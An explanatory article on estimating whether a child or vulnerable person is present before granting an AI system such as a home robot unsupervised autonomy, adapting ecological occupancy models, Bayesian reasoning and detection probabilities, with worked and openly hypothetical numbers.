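# Estimating Who Is Present Before Granting an AI System Autonomy

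## What is being decided, and what counts as someone being present?

Estimating who is present before granting an AI system autonomy means judging, from incomplete evidence, whether a child or another vulnerable person is in the place where the system will act without supervision. The deployer, meaning the firm or person who puts the system to work, must make this judgement but can rarely look everywhere or ask everyone. Ecologists have the same trouble with rare animals, since surveyors who find no frogs may have missed them. Since the early 2000s, ecologists have developed statistical methods called occupancy models to estimate how many sites hold a species that surveys often miss. Applying these methods to AI systems is an adaptation with no established literature, and family homes differ from ponds in ways that affect the calculations.

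### What a grant of autonomy permits

A *grant of autonomy* is permission for an AI system to act in an environment for a stated period without a person approving each action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It ranks five roles for the user, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written at the oil company ExxonMobil, uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for what an organisation allows it to do. Up to the third of its five permission levels, people approve the agent's actions or have some way to reverse or mitigate them. A grant of autonomy starts roughly at the fourth level. From that level on,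 people set goals and limits in advance and approve no individual step, even an irreversible one.

Their procedure for choosing a level depends on whether the risk is acceptable, which they leave to an organisation's existing risk assessment. The answer depends partly on who is present, which neither scale covers. Feng and colleagues come closer with their proposal for autonomy certificates. An outside body would certify an agent for one operational environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate when the environment changed, as in their example of a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. A baby coming home also changes the environment, but without a software update.

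An *environment*, or site, is the bounded unit about which the deployer judges presence, such as one home, one vehicle or one account. Deployers can see much more in some environments than in others. 1X's *NEO* is a 66-pound humanoid home robot that "works autonomously by default". The owner lists the chores, schedules a time and comes back to a cleaner home. 1X planned to start US deliveries in 2026, with basic autonomy on arrival and a remote employee to guide the robot through unfamiliar chores. In its FAQ, as quoted in TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*, the company tells users to "remain attentive during operation", especially around children, vulnerable people or pets. An owner who has gone out cannot do that. Running the robot while the owner is out is compatible with this advice only if no child or vulnerable person is at home, so someone has to check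 whether one is.

The only evidence of who is using an online assistant is the account and what someone types. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies and found relatives, friends, coworkers and even strangers using a single subscription. An adult's payment card is therefore weak evidence of who is typing. An agent working in a household's shared files and messages can also harm people who may never use it. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), which tests agents in simulated mailboxes and businesses, assumes that the user delegates a job and then stops watching, while messages from other people continue to reach the agent. The user can hardly take back an email once the agent has sent it.

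### Vulnerability as a relation

A list of groups, such as children, older adults and people with certain diagnoses, is not enough to decide whom to look for. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which is about chatbots with a caring manner, argues that such a list can never be complete and that its entries overlap. For example, it is unclear which rule should govern a user of seventy-eight who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. A list also treats vulnerability as permanent, though a divorce or a lost job can change it within a few months. Drawing on earlier bioethics, the paper instead defines vulnerability as a relation between a person, a situation and a form of exposure. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, also argues against reducing vulnerability to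 group membership, because people of every kind disclose more to an agent and rely on it more as they come to trust it. This is expert opinion about where the risks are heading, and the workshop did not measure them.

A *vulnerable party* is someone whom an AI system's unsupervised actions could harm more than they would harm other people, or who is less able to refuse, avoid or recover from the harm. Whether someone is vulnerable therefore depends on both the person and what the system may do. For example, a four-year-old is vulnerable to a robot carrying a pan of hot water, but hardly vulnerable to an agent that sorts a stranger's invoices.

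The philosophers Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds, whom Xu and colleagues follow, sort vulnerability by its source. *Inherent* vulnerability comes with having a body and needing care. *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances such as bereavement, isolation or poverty. *Pathogenic* vulnerability comes from measures meant to help, which matters to anyone planning a search. For example, an agent that reads household messages for signs of abuse and reports them to the account holder endangers the victim if the account holder is the abuser. Xu and colleagues also sort vulnerability by what is at stake, into five *vulnerability situations*: physical safety, the regulation of emotion, the formation of beliefs, authorship of one's own decisions, and attachment to the system. A home robot mostly affects physical safety, while a conversational assistant often affects the other four, so a deployer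 may need to look for different people in the same household for each product.

Xu and colleagues still use group membership as a prior, a reason to raise protection before any evidence arrives about the particular person. They think this prior is indispensable for minors, because a chatbot's influence on what a child expects of relationships may never show in the conversation. They object to using group membership as a gate, where it alone determines how the system treats someone. That objection applies to a search for "a child under six", but it has less force for robots than for chatbots, because small children as a class cannot read a warning light, reliably get out of the way or explain afterwards what happened. Older adults have far less in common with one another.

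### Presence, exposure and vulnerability

A person is *present* if they are within the environment during the grant. They are *exposed* if the system's sensing, records or actions can reach them. A person can be one without the other, and neither implies that they are vulnerable.

A child may visit her grandparents every Sunday even though their house receives no school letters and has no cot. A robot that works there only on weekdays will never meet her, but one that also works at weekends will share the house with her about one day in seven. Whether she counts as present therefore depends on the hours in which the robot is allowed to act autonomously, so asking who lives in the house is not enough to settle it.

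One hard case for exposure is a teenager in another city who has emailed his aunt about an eating disorder. He has never been in her house, but her email agent can read and forward his messages. Chen and colleagues would call him a *non-user*, someone who does not operate an assistant but is implicated by it through stored information, sensing in a shared space, or its outputs and actions. Non-users fill 23 of the 123 roles they counted across their studies. Those figures reflect what researchers chose to study, so they don't show how common non-users are in real households. A toddler asleep behind a door that the robot cannot open is the opposite case, present but not exposed for now.

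*RobotValues* (2026), a test set of dilemmas for household robots, counts a person only when the robot's immediate decision materially affects them. Living in the household is not enough, and a visiting neighbour can qualify. This rule works for one decision at a time, but a grant of autonomy covers weeks of decisions that nobody has yet specified, so the deployer has to consider everyone the robot could affect by anything it may do.

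An adult in a temporary crisis poses a different problem, because the deployer knows the person is present and exposed but cannot see the vulnerability. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, people turned to the assistant in crisis states, and the most common sources of vulnerability were isolation, relationship crises and conflict. Strong support systems appeared more often than collapsed ones, so having support does not rule out vulnerability. Even a visible event may not reveal the person's state. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combodied Agents* that when an older adult misses a dose of medication, a robot can bring the pills without anyone knowing whether the person forgot, is confused, has side effects or has refused them. Occupancy methods can handle such cases only if the deployer defines the party by the state ("an adult in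 acute distress") and has a check that can detect it, which is much harder than detecting a child.

### Party, boundary and period

A deployer cannot answer "Is a vulnerable person there?" without first stating who counts, within what boundary and over what period. Efford and Dawson (2012), in *Occupancy in continuous habitat*, use the usual definition of occupancy, the probability that a site has at least one individual of the species. They show that for an arbitrary plot, occupancy depends on the plot's size as well as on how many animals there are and how they range, so a larger plot is more likely to contain one. Similarly, a robot that carries rubbish through a shared lobby is more likely to meet a child than one confined to a kitchen, even when the same children live in the building.

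Longer periods have a similar effect. Steenweg, Hebblewhite and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling scales define occupancy and underlying occupancy-abundance relationships in animals*, used simulations and camera records of eleven mammals to show that longer surveys raise estimated occupancy even when the number of animals stays the same. The estimate climbs quickly for rare species. In a household, the grandchild who visits on Sundays would likewise count as present over any four weeks, though not on a given Tuesday.

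Ecologists also distinguish living in a place from using it. *Examining human–carnivore interactions using a socio-ecological framework* divides an Indian landscape into cells of 52 square kilometres. Jackals, foxes and hyenas have home ranges smaller than a cell, so the study treats its estimates for them as true occupancy. Wolves and dholes (wild dogs) range more widely, so for them the same parameter is only the probability that they use the cell. A deployer can count children who live in the home or children who use it, but has to say which group the estimate covers.

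Borderline cases need a rule, and the rule will look a little arbitrary. In its simulated bird surveys, *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* counts a site as occupied when the core of at least one bird's territory overlaps the observer's sampling range. This includes birds with only about 1% of their movements inside the range. A similar rule for people could count someone who visits once in four weeks for just under seven hours, which is 1% of that time.

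In the running example, a firm wants to let a robot work unattended in 1,000 homes for four weeks. The party is a child under six, the boundary is everything behind the front door, and a child counts as present if they live in the home or visit it every week during that period. A child is present in 20% of such homes, and when a child is present, one check has a 50% chance of finding them. These numbers are made up for illustration and kept round to make the arithmetic easy.

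### What a search can get right and wrong

A *check* is one attempt to find out whether a vulnerable party is present, such as a question to the owner, a walk through the rooms or an hour of camera footage. Ecologists call it a survey or a visit. There are four possible outcomes, because a vulnerable party may or may not be in the home and the check may or may not report one. The numbers below are what the firm should expect if it checks each home once, assuming a check never reports a child who is not there.

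| True state | Search reports a child | Search finds no one |
|---|---|---|
| Child present (200 homes) | Correct detection: 100 | False absence: 100 |
| No child present (800 homes) | False presence: 0 | Correct finding of absence: 800 |

The firm sees only the columns, so it knows that the checks found nothing in 900 homes but not which 100 of those homes have a small child. A *false absence* (the party is present and the checks find no one) puts an unsupervised robot in a home with a small child. A *false presence* (a check reports a party and there is none) denies a household a robot it could have had. The table's zero for false presences is a simplification, since real detectors will produce some.

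*Do Mesocarnivores Respond to the Seasonality in Management Practices* describes how ecologists correct for false absences, a method it credits to MacKenzie and colleagues. Ecologists survey each site repeatedly, estimate from the repeats how often a survey finds the species where it occurs, and use that rate to correct their estimate of occupancy.

The calculation depends on how common the party is, how good a check is and how many checks there are. The *occupancy probability*, ψ (the Greek letter psi), is the probability, before any check, that a vulnerable party is present in an environment of a given kind. In the example, ψ = 0.20. The *detection probability*, p, is the probability that one check finds a party who is present, so it applies only to occupied homes. In the example, p = 0.50. Its value depends on the checker as well as the party. In *The power of monitoring*, a survey of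 frogs that live in bromeliads, p was 0.61 for an experienced observer and 0.38 for an inexperienced one.

K is the number of checks. The *cumulative detection probability*, p*, is the probability that at least one of the K checks finds a party who is present. If the checks are independent and equally good, a party escapes one check with probability 1 − p and all of them with probability (1 − p)^K, so

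p* = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Two checks in the example give 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Repeated checks also raised p* for the endangered rodent in *Unraveling abundance from occurrence*. Over one month, a single check had an estimated p of 0.47, and an average of two checks gave a p* of 0.72. Over four months, p was 0.40, and an average of seven checks gave a p* of 0.97, with a wide 90% interval of 0.32 to 0.99.

The basic method also assumes *closure*, meaning that presence or absence does not change while the deployer is making the checks. Counting weekly visitors as present keeps a home's status fixed for the four weeks, but it also means that p cannot be the same for every child. A walk through the rooms on a Tuesday has no chance of finding a grandchild who visits only on Sundays.

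The chance of a miss, 1 − p*, is the probability that every check finds no one when a child is there. To decide whether to switch the robot on, the firm needs the *remaining probability of presence*, which is the probability that a child is there given that every check found no one. This probability depends on both p* and ψ.

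## If a search finds no one, how likely is it that someone is there?

Suppose the firm checks each of its 1,000 homes three times. A child is present in 200 of them, and the chance that all three checks miss the child is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the firm should expect to miss the child in 25 homes. The checks also find no one in the 800 homes without a child. In total, 825 homes have a *clean search*, meaning that every check found no one. A child is present in 25 of these homes, so the probability that a child is present after a clean search is 25/825, or about 3.0%.

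For any occupancy probability ψ, detection probability p and number of checks K, the same calculation is

remaining probability = ψ(1 − p)^K / [ψ(1 − p)^K + (1 − ψ)].

This formula applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The numerator multiplies ψ by the chance of a miss, (1 − p)^K, to give the probability that a home has a child and still gets a clean search. The denominator is the total probability of a clean search, so it adds 1 − ψ, the probability that there is no child. The 1 − ψ term has no multiplier because the example has no false presences, so a home without a child always gets a clean search. Dividing by the denominator leaves out the homes where the firm has found a child.

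The arithmetic is easier in odds. The firm starts with 200 homes that have a child and 800 that don't, so the odds are 1 to 4. Each clean check multiplies the odds by 1 − p, which here halves them. After three clean checks the odds are 1 to 32, which is the same 3.0%. After five they are 1 to 128, or about 0.8%, and they never reach zero. *Inferring the absence of a species*, a study of three European snakes, treats absence as something a surveyor can only infer with some degree of probability, even though presence can be confirmed.

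Most people find this kind of reasoning hard. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which only 4% of participants solved such problems when the numbers were given as probabilities, and 24% when they were given as counts. Many of those who failed with counts had turned them back into probabilities. Whoever approves the robot should therefore probably see the final count, "25 of these 825 homes", and not just the numbers needed to calculate it.

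### Mistaking the chance of a miss for the chance of presence

*Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect* (Wintle, Walshe and colleagues, 2012) works through an ecological example with 1,000 sites, each surveyed six times. Where the species is present, one survey finds it half the time, so all six miss it with probability 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. If the species occupies one site in four, the surveys miss it at about 4 of the 250 occupied sites. The other 750 sites are empty, so the probability that a site is occupied when all six surveys found nothing is 4/754, or about 0.005. If the species occupies three sites in four, the surveys miss it at about 12 of the 750 occupied sites and only 250 are empty, so the probability is 12/262, or about 0.046.

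In both cases, the surveys had a 0.016 chance of missing the species if it was there. As an estimate of the chance that the species is there even though the surveys didn't find it, 0.016 is three times too high in one case and about three times too low in the other.

Treating the chance that a search would miss someone as the chance that someone is there after it finds no one is an example of the *inverse fallacy*, which mistakes the probability of A given B for the probability of B given A. Villejoubert and Mandel (2002), in *The inverse fallacy*, gave 45 people a series of probability problems and found that the inverse probabilities predicted how far their answers strayed from Bayes' theorem. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, discusses a well-known medical example. A woman of forty has a 1% chance of breast cancer before screening. The test is positive for 80% of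 women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. After a positive test, her chance of cancer is 7.8%, but most physicians in one study put it at 70–80%, close to the 80% detection rate given in the question.

Professionals make the same mistake with searches that find nothing. Wintle and colleagues name three ecological papers that make it, including Pellet and Schmidt (2005), *Monitoring distributions using call surveys*. Pellet and Schmidt listened for frogs and toads at 27 ponds in western Switzerland and calculated how many silent visits a surveyor needs "to be 95% confident that a species is absent". But they set (1 − p)^K to 5%, and that expression is the chance that K visits all miss a species that is present. They also estimated ψ for each species, so the formula can give the figure they wanted.

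| Species | Estimated ψ | p per visit | Visits for "95%" | Chance of a miss | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree frog | 0.73 | 0.74 | 3 | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| Natterjack toad | 0.49 | 0.44 | 6 | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Midwife toad | 0.13 | 0.57 | 4 | 3.4% | 0.5% |

The last two columns rank the species in opposite orders. The tree frog is the hardest to miss, but it is also the most likely to be present at a pond where it wasn't heard, because it lives at most of the ponds. The midwife toad's figures are uncertain, since it was found at only three. The mistake did no harm here, as all three remaining probabilities are below 5%, but that is partly luck. The number of visits had to be rounded up to a whole number, which made the searches more thorough than the calculation required. A search with exactly a 5% chance of missing the tree frog would have left a remaining probability of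 about 12%.

In the running example, the fallacy makes a manager too cautious. Mistaking the 12.5% chance of a miss for the chance that a child is there would overstate the risk fourfold. In a development built for young families, where a small child might be present in 60% of homes, the same mistake would understate the risk, because the chance that a child is there after three clean checks would be 15.8%.

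### Is the starting probability subjective?

The formula needs a value for ψ before anyone has searched, and many people distrust a safety calculation that begins with a guess. The calculation also raises a philosophical worry. *Calculating the probability of absence using the Credible Interval Value*, a paper on surveys for rare and invasive species, points out that anyone who asks for the probability that a species was truly absent has to accept a Bayesian view of probability. On the rival view, probabilities are long-run frequencies, and one particular home either has a child in it or does not. The worry matters less for a firm with 1,000 homes than for a single owner. Across all the homes with clean searches, 3.0% is the share in which the firm should expect a child to be present, and it becomes a degree of belief only when the firm applies it to one particular home.

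Wintle and colleagues reply that searchers use a starting probability anyway. An ornithologist looking for spotted owls in a rich, mature forest strongly expects them to be there and will keep searching after many silent nights, but will give up sooner in poor habitat. Writing down this probability, ψ, lets other people see and dispute it. For people who want to minimize subjectivity, Wintle and colleagues recommend taking ψ from earlier studies or previous seasons.

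An estimate that leaves out ψ still assumes a value for it. If m is the chance of a miss, the probability that someone is there after a search finds no one equals m only when ψ = 1/(2 − m). Someone who reports a 12.5% chance of a miss as the chance that a child is there has therefore assumed, probably without noticing, that 53% of the homes have one. With more thorough searches, the assumed value gets closer to 50%.

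Openly choosing 50% as a neutral default is no better. Wintle and colleagues consider a species known to occur at 10% of sites, which each survey detects 30% of the time where it is present. To be 99% sure the species is absent from a site, a surveyor who starts from 0.5 needs 13 surveys that don't find it, while one who starts from 0.10 needs seven. The six extra surveys waste scarce money. If a vulnerable party is present in most homes, a default of 50% would instead lead to too few checks.

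The objectors are right that the answer moves a great deal with ψ. With p = 0.50, the remaining probabilities are:

| ψ | After three clean checks | After five clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.10 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.40 | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.60 | 15.8% | 4.5% |

Each check that finds no one cuts everyone's odds that someone is there by the same factor, so the ratio between the odds of two people who start with different values of ψ never changes. The odds in the bottom row stay 28.5 times those in the top row however many checks the firm makes. But the difference between the two probabilities shrinks, from 15 percentage points after three checks to about 4 after five. A firm and a regulator who cannot agree on ψ may therefore still agree on whether to switch the robot on, if the search was thorough enough.

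Some ecologists think the dispute matters little in practice. *Designing monitoring programs that can infer species absence* (2016), the abstract of a talk, compares survey plans made with and without prevalence (how common a species is) for 12 reptile species. It argues that planners usually need not consider prevalence, because the two plans are often similar and, for species that are hard to detect, both require more visits than is feasible. Cruickshank (2017), in *Dealing with uncertainty in amphibian and reptile population monitoring for conservation*, reports that among 12 Swiss reptiles, the two methods differed by fewer than two visits for eight species but by more than 14 for the Aesculapian snake.

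That argument applies to planning a search. It does not justify treating the chance of a miss as the probability that someone is there after a search has found no one. Cruickshank accepts this, and his thesis recommends the Bayesian formula wherever a meaningful estimate of prevalence exists. Where none exists, the thesis uses the chance of a miss, but only as the proportion of occupied sites that surveyors will overlook and developers may then destroy. A firm with no credible ψ could likewise report that its three checks will miss one in eight of the homes that have a small child. That would be true and useful, but it would not give the probability that any particular home has a small child.

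### Choosing a reference class

Even a firm with good data must choose a *reference class*, the group of homes whose rate of presence serves as the starting probability for the home in question. The class could be all homes in the country, all homes of people who ordered this robot, or all homes whose owners declared that no children live there. The rates may differ widely. People who buy a robot to do chores may be more likely than average to be exhausted parents, or to be older people living alone, and the firm can't learn which from national statistics.

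Cruickshank had the same problem with maps. To estimate how common the smooth snake is, he divided the relevant parts of Switzerland into squares and counted those with a record of the snake. The prevalence was 0.046 with squares 1 km across, 0.362 with 5 km squares and 0.595 with 10 km squares. He argues that most species have no natural scale. If a smooth snake is present, one visit finds it with a probability of about 0.21. Assuming that figure is the same for every size of square, the probability that a snake is there after three visits have found none is 2%, 22% or 42%, depending on the size of the squares.

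The boundary is usually obvious for a home, but there are many other ways to draw the class. Mandel considers a real woman awaiting her test result, for whom the 1% rate for women of forty is too low if she has several risk factors and too high if she has few. The ideal class would consist of people exactly like her, but no such sample exists. Mandel suggests starting from a relevant, available rate and adjusting it for what else she knows, and warns that optimistic people may give too little weight to factors that raise their risk. A firm that earns money from every robot it switches on is similarly tempted to give too little weight to factors that make it more likely someone is there.

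Data can guide the adjustment. Wintle and colleagues modelled ψ for an Australian tree frog from the size of the stream and the presence of palms. Their estimates were about 0.05 on the smallest streams with palms and between 0.7 and 0.9 in large catchments. A firm could relate ψ to the number of bedrooms or the age of the owner in the same way, if it had data from enough homes where it knew whether someone was present.

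Homes that declared no children need special care because the declaration is itself a check. Suppose that half the owners with a small child present fail to mention the child, perhaps because they want the robot, or because they are grandparents and the child only visits. Then 900 of the 1,000 homes declare no children, and a child is present in 100 of those. The firm can use 11.1% as the starting probability for these homes, and two more clean checks reduce it to 3.0%, the same result as three clean checks starting from 20%. But if the firm starts from 11.1% and also counts the declaration as one of the three checks, it uses the same evidence twice and gets 1.5%, about half the correct probability.

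The choice of class can make searching look unnecessary. Cruickshank wanted the remaining probability of presence to fall below 5%, but with 1 km squares the smooth snake's probability is 4.6% before any search, so the formula gives zero visits. He calls this worrying because prevalence tends to be lowest at the scale of a single patch of land, where conservationists usually have to judge absence. A firm with the same 5% limit could approve 1,000 homes from a class with a 4% rate without checking any of them, and a small child would be present in about 40. Whether or not 5% is a sensible limit, the firm should at least choose its class before it knows which classes would let it skip the search.

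### Why past sightings understate presence

The easiest source for ψ is usually a record of where people have seen the party before. Petitot, Manceau and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability*, applied the Bayesian formula to amphibians in southern France. Using a regional database of more than 50,000 observations, they set each species' starting probability to the share of the area's 122 known ponds where it had been seen at least once in the previous ten years. They conceded that prevalence may be hard to estimate even from such a database, and also did the calculation without it.

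A pond may have no recorded sightings because nobody visited it or because the visitor missed the animal. Pellet and Schmidt heard natterjack toads at 10 of their 27 ponds, or 37%, but estimated that 49% were occupied after correcting for missed toads. With 37% as the starting probability, the chance that toads are present after three silent visits would be 9%, but the better estimate of 49% gives 14%.

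The same thing happens in the running example if the firm takes ψ from an earlier trial in which it checked each home once. It would have found a child in 100 of 1,000 homes and put ψ at 0.10 instead of 0.20. After three checks of a new home that find no one, it would then estimate a 1.4% chance that a child is there, less than half the true 3.0%. The firm has allowed for missed children in the new search but not in the earlier trial. To correct ψ, it needs repeated checks of the same homes.

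Records can also overcount. A ten-year window may include ponds that the animals have since left, and a cot bought eight years ago suggests a child who is no longer under six. Old household records therefore don't always give a safe lower limit.

Records that list only successes are worse still. Cruickshank explains that sightings without a corresponding record of failed searches can show where a species is relatively more common, but not what proportion of sites it occupies. A file of incidents in which robots met small children might show that these incidents happen more often in larger homes. It could not be used to estimate ψ, because it would not include the number of homes where someone had looked and found no child. To get a usable rate, the firm has to log the checks that found no one as well as those that found a child.

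## How can the rate of presence be estimated when some people are always missed?

A complete log of checks does not show how many children the checks missed. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, used repeated visits to wildlife sites to estimate how many sites had a species that every visit missed. Their method assumes closure, meaning that a species present at a site on one visit is present on all of them. If any visit finds the species, the visits to that site that didn't find it must have missed it. The method uses these misses to estimate how often a visit fails to find a species that is present.

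### The probability of a detection history

Surveyors record each site's results as a *detection history*, a row of digits with 1 for a visit that found the species and 0 for one that did not. At a site with the history 01010, the species was present, the first visit missed it, the second found it, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of these events gives the probability of the whole history:

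Pr(01010) = ψ(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₃)p₄(1 − p₅).

The subscripts allow p to differ between visits, for example because frogs call less on cold nights. In the running example, ψ is 0.20 and p is 0.50 on every visit, so the probability is 0.20 × 0.5⁵ = 0.00625, or one home in 160.

A history of zeros can arise in two ways. Either the species was present and every visit missed it, or it was absent. The probability is therefore a sum:

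Pr(00000) = ψ(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅) + (1 − ψ).

In the example, this is 0.00625 + 0.80 = 0.80625. This sum is also the denominator of the formula for the remaining probability of presence.

If the sites are independent, multiplying the probabilities of all their histories gives the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the whole data set for given values of ψ and p. The *maximum likelihood* estimates are the values of ψ and p that maximize the likelihood. When ψ and p are the same at every site, a spreadsheet can calculate the estimates from just the number of sites, the number with at least one detection and the number of detections on each visit.

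MacKenzie and colleagues adapted this approach from mark–recapture studies, in which biologists catch, mark and release animals and use the recaptures to estimate how many they never caught. Occupancy surveys have the advantage that surveyors know at how many sites they never detected the species, so they only have to estimate what fraction of those sites it occupies.

### A pilot in 200 homes

Suppose the firm picks 200 of its 1,000 homes at random and checks each one three times within a week. The results are:

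| Checks that found a child | Histories | Homes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 165 |
| One | 100, 010, 001 | 15 |
| Two | 110, 101, 011 | 15 |
| Three | 111 | 5 |

The firm found a child in 35 homes (17.5%) and in 60 of its 600 checks. The 17.5% underestimates ψ because it leaves out homes where all three checks missed the child.

To correct it, the firm starts with the 35 homes where it knows there is a child. Checks there found the child 60 times out of 105, or 57% of the time. That is too high as an estimate of p, again because it leaves out the homes where every check failed. In homes with at least one detection, the expected success rate is p divided by p*, the probability that at least one check succeeds. The firm therefore has to solve

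p/p* = 60/(3 × 35) = 0.571, where p* = 1 − (1 − p)³.

If p were 0.4, the ratio would be 0.510, and if p were 0.6, it would be 0.641. A p of 0.5 gives 0.5/0.875 = 0.571, which matches. Three checks therefore find a child who is present 87.5% of the time, and

ψ = 35/(200 × 0.875) = 0.20.

So about 40 of the 200 homes have a small child, including five of the 165 where the firm found none. *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous* (Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues, 2014) gives these two equations as the maximum likelihood solution when ψ and p are constant.

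The pilot's numbers match the true values exactly because they were chosen to. A real pilot would miss them by some amount, and MacKenzie and Royle (2005), in *Designing occupancy studies*, give a formula for the likely size of the error. For s sites with K checks each, the variance of the estimate of ψ is approximately

(ψ/s) × [(1 − ψ) + (1 − p*)/(p* − Kp(1 − p)^(K−1))].

The first term in the square brackets is the uncertainty from which homes happened to be sampled, and the second is the extra uncertainty from missed children. For the pilot, the terms are 0.80 and 0.25. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is 0.032, which gives an approximate 95% interval for ψ of 14% to 26%. If p is exactly 0.5, the remaining probability after three clean checks could then be between 1.9% and 4.3%, rather than exactly 3.0%.

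Spreading the same 600 checks differently would not help. Checking 300 homes twice would give a standard error of about 0.035, and checking 150 homes four times would give 0.034.

### Why one check per home is not enough

If the firm had checked each of the 200 homes only once, it would have expected to find a child in 20. That result fits three combinations equally well: ψ = 0.20 with p = 0.50, ψ = 0.50 with p = 0.20, and ψ = 0.10 with p = 1 (no misses). The likelihood depends only on the product of ψ and p, which *Evaluating multi-season occupancy models with autocorrelation fitted to heterogeneous datasets* (2025) calls the apparent occupancy probability. Checking more homes once each would measure this product more precisely but would not separate ψ from p.

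Repeated checks distinguish a low rate of presence from a low chance of detection because detections cluster in the occupied homes. If every home had a child and each check had only a 10% chance of finding one, the firm would again expect 60 detections in 600 checks, but they would be spread over about 54 homes, and only about six of those would have more than one. In the pilot, the detections fell in 35 homes, and 20 of those had more than one. A mixture of empty homes and homes where checks often succeed explains this pattern much better.

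Guillera-Arroita and colleagues describe a test based on the same comparison. If a child were present in all 200 homes, three checks would miss the child in 0.9³, or 72.9%, of them. The pilot found no one in 82.5%, so the estimate of ψ is below 1. When the share of sites with no detections is lower than expected under full occupancy, the maximum likelihood estimate is that every site is occupied. With few sites and few detections, this can happen even when the true occupancy is low.

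Some statisticians think a single visit can be enough. Lele, Moreno and Bayne (2012), in *Dealing with detection error in site occupancy surveys*, proposed a method that uses one survey per site. This saves money, makes old records usable, and removes the need to assume closure, meaning that presence doesn't change between visits. Other researchers then showed that single-visit methods can fail, and Sólymos and Lele (2015), in *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods*, set out conditions that the earlier papers had left unstated. Either presence or detection must depend on something continuous, such as minutes of footage, and must follow a suitable curve. The factors that affect presence and those that affect detection must also not overlap completely.

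Without repeats, estimating p and ψ separately depends on the assumed shape of the curve that relates p to the length of the footage. If p rises exponentially with length, halving it at every length gives another exponential curve, so a p half as large and a ψ twice as large would fit the data equally well. If p follows the S-shaped logistic curve, which levels off at 1, the halved curve is no longer logistic, so assuming a logistic curve settles how large p is. But if detection actually levels off at 0.6, perhaps because some children stay in rooms without a camera, that assumption is wrong and makes the estimate wrong too.

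Sólymos and Lele argue that such cases are rare in practice and that repeated visits also depend on an assumption, closure, which often fails. They concede that separating ψ from p with a single survey is extremely difficult even when the conditions hold, because a yes or no from each site gives so little information. In homes, a ceiling on detection seems likely, because few families would allow a camera in every room. A firm that can make a second check should do so.

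### Letting ψ and p vary

A studio flat and a four-bedroom house are unlikely to have the same ψ. The model cannot estimate a separate ψ and p for every home, because there would be more unknowns than the data could determine. MacKenzie and colleagues instead relate them to *covariates*, which are measured features of a site or a visit, through logistic regression. For home i and check j, with one covariate each, the equations are

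log[ψᵢ/(1 − ψᵢ)] = β₀ + β₁xᵢ

log[pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)] = α₀ + α₁wᵢⱼ.

The left-hand sides are the natural logarithms of the odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The covariate x describes the home and w describes the check. Fitting the model means estimating the βs and αs, which determine ψ and p.

For example, let x be the number of bedrooms, with β₀ = −3 and β₁ = 0.6. A small child is then present in 8% of one-bedroom homes, 23% of three-bedroom homes and 35% of four-bedroom homes. Let w be 1 for a check during nursery hours and 0 at other times, with α₀ = 0 and α₁ = −1.4. If a child is present, a check then has a 20% chance of finding them during nursery hours and a 50% chance at other times. x could also be the type of building or the owner's age, and w could be the method of the check or who carried it out.

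A covariate for ψ must stay fixed during the checks. A covariate for p can change from one check to the next, but the firm must be able to record it whether or not the check finds anyone. The firm could use the time of day, for example, but not whether a child was asleep, since it cannot know that about a child it missed.

Covariates help distinguish a low rate of presence from a low rate of detection. If the firm checked flats mostly during nursery hours and houses mostly in the evening, a simple comparison of detections would make flats look safer than they are. Valença-Barbosa, Lima and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Disease Vector Occurrence When Detection Is Imperfect II*, measured the effect of ignoring missed detections at rural homes in north-eastern Brazil. Control workers searched 203 structures, including houses, corrals and woodpiles, three times each for the blood-feeding bugs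 that spread Chagas disease. Ordinary regressions, which treated a failure to find bugs as proof of absence, gave covariate effects about four times smaller on average than the occupancy model did. Their standard errors were also about four times smaller, which made the less accurate estimates look more precise.

The same two equations are still in use. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) combines them with the scores that machine-learning classifiers give to wildlife photographs and sound recordings. A high score counts as evidence that the species was there, and an expert's confirmation counts as a detection.

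### What the model assumes

For the running example, the basic model requires the following:

- Closure holds, so no home gains or loses a small child during the week of checks.
- A check never reports a child who is not there.
- When a child is present, missing the child on one check does not make a miss on the next check more or less likely.
- Finding a child in one home does not change the chance of finding one in another, once the covariates are taken into account.
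- ψ is the same in every home, and p is the same for every check, except for differences that the covariates explain.
- The pilot homes are a random sample of the homes to which the firm will apply the estimate.

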